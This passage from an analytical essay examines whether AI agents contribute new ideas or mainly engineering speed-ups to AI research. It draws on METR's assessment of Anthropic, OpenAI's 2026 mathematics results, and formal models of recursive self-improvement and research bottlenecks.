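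This is far below what the staff report. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

Even accurate answers would not have to match the company's progress, because research needs more than staff time. Experiments wait for chips, and large training runs take weeks however fast anyone types. Suppose that progress rises with staff productivity $u$ as $u^b$, where $b$ measures how much depends on people's work. A twelvefold gain in productivity and a 1.6-fold gain in progress would then imply

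$$b = \frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 12} \approx 0.19$$

If the gain were only twofold, closer to Kwa's lower bound, $b$ would be about 0.68. In the first case, the company is short of something other than labour, and a second twelvefold gain in productivity would speed up progress by only another factor of 1.6. In the second case, AI that made researchers ten times as productive would speed up progress nearly fivefold. The polls don't show which case is right, which is one reason forecasts from the same report differ so much.

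METR looked for the bottlenecks that a low $b$ would imply, in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of any that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing information. A table in the public version lists what METR saw but can't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

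Some of this material would help answer whether AI has had new ideas. According to METR's summary of its access, Anthropic provided data that attributed progress to particular staff members, as well as internal documents on research contributions that AI had made by itself. An outsider with this information could place each improvement on the five-level scale and see who thought of it, but people outside Anthropic and METR have only METR's general conclusions.

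Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that could lead to such contributions soon. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research and development, because Claude could lead that share, under supervision, without leading the most important parts.

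Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

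Anthropic may be hiding new methods, since rivals wouldn't need a roadmap to methods they already know. But a roadmap could also consist of ordinary things that rivals haven't yet done, such as how to divide computing power between projects, which kinds of practice task work best, or how to run thousands of agents without wasting their output. Even if it includes new methods, Anthropic's researchers may have invented them rather than its AI. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the following weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

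### Why faster progress doesn't require new ideas from AI

Progress on benchmarks has sped up before, following the introduction of a new method. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence on three that progress had sped up relative to a steady trend since 2023. The speed-up seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

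So a steeper line on an index could reflect many small improvements or a new method, possibly one devised entirely by people. Epoch could not even determine exactly how fast progress now is from the index alone, because several curves fit the data well.

The interviews at Anthropic point to another route. Brinsa reports that, according to one researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI help had led them to try far more ideas. An idea is worth testing if its chance of success $q$ times its value $V$ exceeds the cost $c$ of testing it:

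$$q\,V > c$$

An unusual idea with a 2% chance of saving 30 days of work has an expected saving of 0.6 days. That doesn't justify a day and a half of a researcher's time to implement it, but the test is worth running if an agent can implement the idea while the researcher spends a tenth of a day on instructions and checks. Saving researchers' time on implementation helps unlikely ideas most, because likely ones were already worth a day or two of work.

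AI could therefore help a laboratory produce more new methods even if people came up with every idea and the agents did only engineering. The calculation leaves out the computing power for the experiment, which can cost more than the researcher's time. Researchers with more results also have to spend longer working out which ones to believe. But this explanation fits what people told METR better than the idea that Claude invents the methods.

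The speedrun gives some reason for caution about this route, since one contributor told METR that ideas were the bottleneck. Someone in that position who implements ideas faster will soon run out of them. Anthropic has far more researchers and computing power, and it presumably had more untested ideas waiting when its agents became good enough to work through them. If agents test ideas faster than people come up with new ones, the acceleration will fade, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, unless agents start contributing ideas as well.

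The distinction between new ideas and engineering gains may hardly matter for the risks, since a dangerous capability is just as dangerous if it comes from many small improvements. It matters more for whether faster progress in AI will speed up further progress.

### Weak and strong recursion

Recursive self-improvement has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, AI speeds up people's research, and the resulting better models help them somewhat more. People still choose the questions, so the pace depends on them. In the strong form, AI systems do the research themselves, and each generation builds the next in less time than the one before it took.

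The two forms have very different consequences. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months. A one-time doubling in speed cuts this to three months, and it stays at three. Now suppose instead that each generation takes 20% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of generations can never exceed

$$6 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{6}{1-0.8} = 30 \text{ months}$$

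Taken literally, this model implies unlimited progress in two and a half years. Some constraint, such as the minimum time for a training run, would stop it long before then, but the model shows why people worry about even a modest gain if it repeats.

METR's evidence for October fits the weak form. AI assists while people direct, and the most important training work still needs people. There are hints of a stronger effect, because AI's share of the acceleration has grown and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. But a year of data from a handful of models is too little to tell a constant doubling time from a growth rate that keeps increasing.

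Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same report as a sign that AI is approaching recursive self-improvement (RSI). He argues that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, that no clear bottleneck stands in the way, and that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation. He also finds it significant that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

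The sceptics' surprise is a good reason to take the acceleration seriously. It is weaker evidence for the strong form, because none of the low forecasts were about who would supply the ideas. Mowshowitz also sees more support for his case in METR's failure to find bottlenecks than METR does, given how often METR's view of them changed.

Forecasts of when AI will lead the research have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. The series behind such forecasts is very short. If Claude led 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, can be fitted by assuming that the odds, $s/(1-s)$ for a share $s$, grow by the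 same factor every month:

$$\left(\frac{0.26/0.74}{0.01/0.99}\right)^{1/6} \approx 1.81$$

On that S-curve, the share of work that Claude leads passes 50% in October 2026 and 95% in March 2027. METR was still on site in October and found people in charge of the most important work. Either the S-curve is wrong or Claude can lead half of the work, as rated by Anthropic's models, while people supply the main ideas.

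METR has also warned that Anthropic may be slow to notice a change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic seems to have passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". The policy concerns the speed of progress, so a laboratory can pass that point even if its agents produce no original ideas.

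## Explanations of why new concepts have been rare in the public record

The public record of agents' work on AI contains plenty of tuning and recombination, a few results that come close to a new method, and no new paradigm. There are six main explanations for this. Agents may improve only what a test can score quickly. Language models may only recombine what they learned in training. People may still be choosing the problems and limiting which changes agents can make. New architectures may need larger-scale tests than agents get to run. Laboratories may be keeping their best results secret. Most human research may also be incremental, so that agents look unoriginal only when compared with an idealised picture of human researchers.

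Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If secrecy is the main reason, agents may already have had important ideas that remain unpublished. If models can only recombine existing ideas, more computing power won't change much. Mathematics is a useful test because models produced results there in 2026 that experts call new.

### Where discovery has sped up

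METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records of discoveries in three fields to look for a change of pace around January 2026. It finds a sharp change in computer security, some change in mathematics and no clear change in algorithms.

| Field | Measure | Earlier pace | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Vulnerabilities disclosed in cURL, a file-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
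| Security | Vulnerabilities disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Mathematics | New preprints in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Mathematics | Solutions to Ben Green's list of 100 open problems | Just under 2 a year | 3 by mid-August, 2 of them with AI |
| Algorithms | Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No change in trend |

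The security figures somewhat overstate the change. In cURL, 12 of the 15 findings credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. In mathematics, preprint counts don't measure discoveries, and the dates for solutions to Paul Erdős's open problems are unreliable.

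METR tracked seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the nanoGPT speedrun and the matrix multiplication exponent. Agents had contributed to progress on two of them, but none showed a clear speedup. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple model improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried.

New concepts may be rarer in the public record of some fields because people spend less on AI there, models suit those fields less well, laboratories disclose less, or the data are worse. The difference in spending could be large. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while METR's agents had $10,000 each for the speedrun.

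### Scores, plateaus and stepping stones

According to Air Street Press, Roberta Raileanu observed that when agents and human experts work on the same open problems, the agents improve early and then stall, while people keep improving when they have more time and computing power. She attributes the difference to agents being good at varying and combining known methods but poor at exploring unfamiliar paths.

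She borrows part of the explanation from *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Early computers needed the vacuum tube, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals. Someone in the 1800s who tried to build a computer by improving the abacus would never have succeeded. A search that keeps only what brings it closer to its goal discards intermediate inventions like the vacuum tube.

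An agent that keeps only changes that improve the score can take much longer to find a new method. Suppose the method needs three changes to a training program, each of which lowers the score until all three are in place, and the agent has a 1 in 50 chance of proposing the right change at each step. If it keeps only improvements, it must make all three changes at once, which takes about $50^3 = 125{,}000$ attempts. If it also keeps half-finished versions, it needs about $3 \times 50 = 150$. The real gap would be smaller, because an agent that keeps half-finished versions also has to explore many that lead nowhere.

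Raileanu therefore suggests keeping a varied population of candidates and rewarding novelty, diversity and interest as well as performance. As a stopgap, she would have a language model judge what people would find interesting, which is a weak point because language models have been poor judges of novelty.

The transformer is evidence against the claim that new paradigms score badly at first, because it beat the best earlier translation systems as soon as it was introduced. But it came after years of work on its components, and an agent that discarded every weak intermediate result might never have reached the successful design.

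Raileanu's team is also trying to train better agents. It built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million different AI research tasks, and found that training on more varied tasks improved performance on unseen ones. To test directly whether the selection rule holds agents back, researchers could run the same model twice with the same long budget, keeping only improvements in one run and also keeping unusual failures in the other. If both runs level off at the same point, the selection rule is not what limits the agents.

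### Recombination, tested on mathematics

Language models learn from human writing, so one might expect them only to rearrange it. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not made a single discovery. Developers have since trained models more heavily on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct answers even if they don't appear in any text. METR mentions this training as one possible reason the situation changed.

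The first historically significant AI proof came in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that one mathematician credited the model with original, ingenious ideas, and that his colleague Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was also impressed. Human mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks.

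In August, OpenAI published ten more results, this time from GPT-6 Astra. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists examined two of the most exciting and found that important steps were already in the literature. One result improved the estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Miller called this research misconduct. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the results and would update the paper.

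The other result was about groups, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining them. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra found one that is not. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". It counts as recombination on the five-level scale, and it settled a question that specialists considered important.

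Matrix multiplication provides better evidence against the view that models can only recombine existing ideas. OpenAI's October exponent of 2.25 is below 2.3078, the proven limit of the laser method with its usual starting object, so tuning within that framework could not have reached it. The new step is about 50 times as large as the six improvements from 2010 to 2024 combined. It also made METR's reading of this series out of date in less than two months.

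The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the result to Bob Beamon's long jump, in a reaction collected in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. The result shows that the model brought something new to this problem, but not that every ingredient was new, because tracing the August results took specialists in each subject, and there are far too many October results for all of them to have been read that closely.

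Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave the company's Co-Scientist agent a question his team had worked on for most of a decade. The first of the agent's five suggestions matched the team's unpublished answer. The essay also describes a trade-off that applies to AI research too. Agents tuned for caution tend to stay close to what is known, while agents tuned for originality make more mistakes.

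A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before 2017 and ask it to improve machine translation. If it could come up with something like the transformer, recombining existing ideas would not be much of a limit. The test would be expensive, and the developers would have to keep every later paper out of the training data.

### What mathematicians have checked in the October release

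The matrix result was part of a batch of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that OpenAI published on 6 October from a model it has not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

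One OpenAI manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. The locations of these zeros determine how prime numbers are spread out. Earlier proofs excluded zeros only from an ever-thinner region near 1, while OpenAI's manuscript excludes all zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that this would earn a person an instant Fields Medal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that this is one of the results for which OpenAI did not follow its standard procedure, and that people edited the text for readability.

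A computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

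Importance is harder to establish than correctness. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field soon after the release. Only seven seemed notable to him, and only one had been verified in Lean, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that the ones he read credited other authors better than earlier manuscripts had. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can say which kinds of problem it still cannot solve.

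A correct proof may also teach people little. In September the same company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" in its present form. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. New ideas are valuable largely because they lead to other results, and they won't do that if nobody can extract them from the proof.

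### Why a proof is easier to check than an architecture

A proof is a finite chain of steps, and a program can check each step against fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem holds for all the cases it covers, and nobody needs to repeat the check on a larger computer. The agent can also run the checker itself as often as needed.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in code, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

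An architecture comes with an empirical claim, such as that it will train better than its rival. The claim may hold at 300 million parameters but fail at 300 billion. It may also depend on the data, the chips, the learning rate, or how carefully someone tuned the rival. Each test is noisy, and no finite number of tests can settle the claim.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's new designs would help at full scale. A small test passes 80% of these, but also 20% of the designs that wouldn't help. The share of passing designs that really help is

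$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 3.9\%$$

The laboratory would need about 26 large training runs to find one good design. A proof checker eliminates false passes, so every proof that passes is correct. This explains why the same generation of models could settle old conjectures in mathematics while agents mostly made small changes in AI research. It also means that success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in designing architectures.

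### Who chooses the problem

In most cases so far, people have set narrow limits on what agents can change. ASI-Arch's agents could rewrite only one layer, and AlphaEvolve's users mark the code it may change, so the agents can't replace the rest of the recipe. People have also often done the hardest part by asking the right question, since many problems in AI research become engineering once someone has stated them well.

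The October release weakens this explanation in two ways. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, which would leave little room for human guidance on each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland would treat this claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

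Human expertise can also contribute in ways that aren't visible in a prompt. METR quotes Anthropic's account of a staff member with no background as a mathematician who asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. But people still chose the problem, trained the model and checked its output.

Some commentators expect agents to take over more of the conceptual work soon. Mowshowitz writes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, but that this will probably change soon. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that AI would have proved at least a million conjectures by the end of 2026. Cunningham and Rush call his view extreme.

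Others expect people to keep choosing the questions. Alex Davies of Google DeepMind can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians understand them and decide what to pursue next. Terence Tao also thinks the mathematical community will have to decide which results matter, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Whether researchers take up questions posed by agents, in mathematics or in AI, could help settle this disagreement. If they did, it would be hard to argue that people made all the important choices.

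### Tests at the scale that matters

ASI-Arch's largest networks had 1.3 billion parameters, and autoresearch judged each change after five minutes of training. A design that is better only in very large models would fail such tests, and no laboratory is known to let an agent try its own untested architecture in a frontier training run.

How much this matters depends on whether research labour can substitute for computing power. Economists often describe the relationship with a formula in which $K$ is experimental computing power and $L$ is research labour, from people or agents:

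$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

If labour and compute substitute easily, with $\rho = 0.5$, ten times as much labour on the same chips gives about 4.3 times as much research. If they don't, with $\rho = -1$, it gives only 1.8 times as much, and even unlimited labour can't more than double the output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily they substitute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their findings were inconclusive.

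Muon is a counterexample, because its advantage appeared on a small network before developers used it on very large ones. The laboratories also do much of their research outside their main training runs. By one estimate, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. Experiments used the rest, though some of these may have been large.

A laboratory could test whether good ideas from agents go unrecognized for lack of large tests. It would take ten designs from agents and ten from people that did equally well in small tests, then train all of them at a much larger size. If the agents' designs still do well as often as the human ones, the shortage of large tests is keeping good ideas from being recognized. If they mostly fail, the agents have learned to make designs that do well only in small tests.

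### What the laboratories keep to themselves

Secrecy would explain why METR found no acceleration in public algorithms while companies were announcing their own efficiency gains. OpenAI, for instance, said that GPT-5.6 Sol had run the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses the next tokens so that the large model only has to check them, and that the resulting improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that laboratories are making more such discoveries without disclosing them.

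Public agents are also weaker at this work than they might be. Anthropic limits Claude Fable 5, so outsiders who use it for architecture research don't see its full ability. METR's published assessment of Anthropic leaves out the details that would show who had which idea.

But METR's staff saw much of the redacted evidence, and they reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. That is the best reason to doubt that new concepts are rare in the public record because a breakthrough is being hidden, at least at Anthropic in October. Companies also have a reason to advertise their results. OpenAI published its mathematics in bulk, and it announced a result on another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, while keeping the 1,147-page proof private.

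The laboratories could resolve most of this without helping their rivals much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. A list of the changes made in a model two generations old, showing whether a person or an AI proposed each one, would be more useful. It would also reveal little to competitors, who would probably have found most of the changes by then.

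### How often people have new ideas

Most human research is incremental too. Gurobi, a program that solves large planning problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. People don't usually take gains like these as a sign that a program's engineers lack creativity.

New paradigms are so rare that their absence says almost nothing about agents. Suppose the field produces one a decade, and agents did a tenth of all AI research over the past 18 months, which is probably generous. If they were exactly as inventive as people, the expected number of paradigms from agents would be

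$$0.1 \times \frac{1.5}{10} = 0.015$$

so there would be about a 98.5% chance of seeing none.

New methods are more common, so they make a better test. About a third of the later nanoGPT speedrun records were inventions, but METR rated none of the four early records that credit an AI agent as inventions. If agents were as inventive as the human contributors, the chance of this would be $(2/3)^4$, or about 20%, so four records are too few to settle the question. If the next eight AI records also contained no invention, the chance would fall to $(2/3)^{12}$, below 1%, which would be strong evidence against this explanation.

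New concepts are also rare in human research, which makes their rarity in agents' work less surprising but probably doesn't explain all of it. In METR's speedrun test, the agents mostly tuned settings. The larger counts of agents' papers and solutions also suggest a gap between agents and humans, although none included a fair human comparison.

### Whether small gains are enough

Some observers think the rarity of new concepts matters little for the future of AI. *Are we just 18 months away from everything*, from the economics newsletter Faster, Please!, describes a feedback loop in which "better AI begets better AI" and no single breakthrough is necessary. The speedrun shows that small steps can multiply into a large gain, but not that such gains would keep the loop going without more people or chips.

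Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues work out when a loop would do that. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research finds better algorithms. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $R$ research effort and $C$ the capability of the models. The acceleration sustains itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

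The first factor is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, measured over a period of steady growth. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If any factor is too small, the product of the three stays below 1 and each round of improvement leads to a smaller one.

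Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since coding agents appeared has been around 9%. That puts the loop at roughly $9/15 = 0.6$ of the strength it needs. Below the threshold, feedback can still speed up progress a great deal. If growth in people and chips alone would improve algorithms at a rate $g$, the feedback adds $0.6g$, then 0.6 of that, and so on:

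$$g\,(1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots) = \frac{g}{1-0.6} = 2.5g$$

This holds only in the long run and if the 0.6 stays constant. At 0.9, the multiple would be ten. The 9% comes from engineers' unreliable reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think that figure has been rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

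Even a loop above the threshold can fade. Suppose that training requires two processes whose computing costs add up, so that $1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2$, and agents can improve only the second. A 1% improvement in $A_2$ then raises overall efficiency by

$$\frac{1/A_2}{1/A_1 + 1/A_2}\ \text{per cent}$$

This is half a per cent when the two are equal, but only a tenth of a per cent once the second process is nine times as efficient as the first. Some processes also have an upper limit. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce spurts of growth, with the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in running trained models faster, and smaller gains in architectures.

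Toby Ord's objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time each trip around the loop takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

Agents therefore don't need new ideas to speed up AI research considerably, as people who expect compounding gains to be enough argue. But the gains run out sooner if agents can improve only the parts that are easy to test. Whether the speedup lasts could then depend on the work in which agents have shown the least originality so far.
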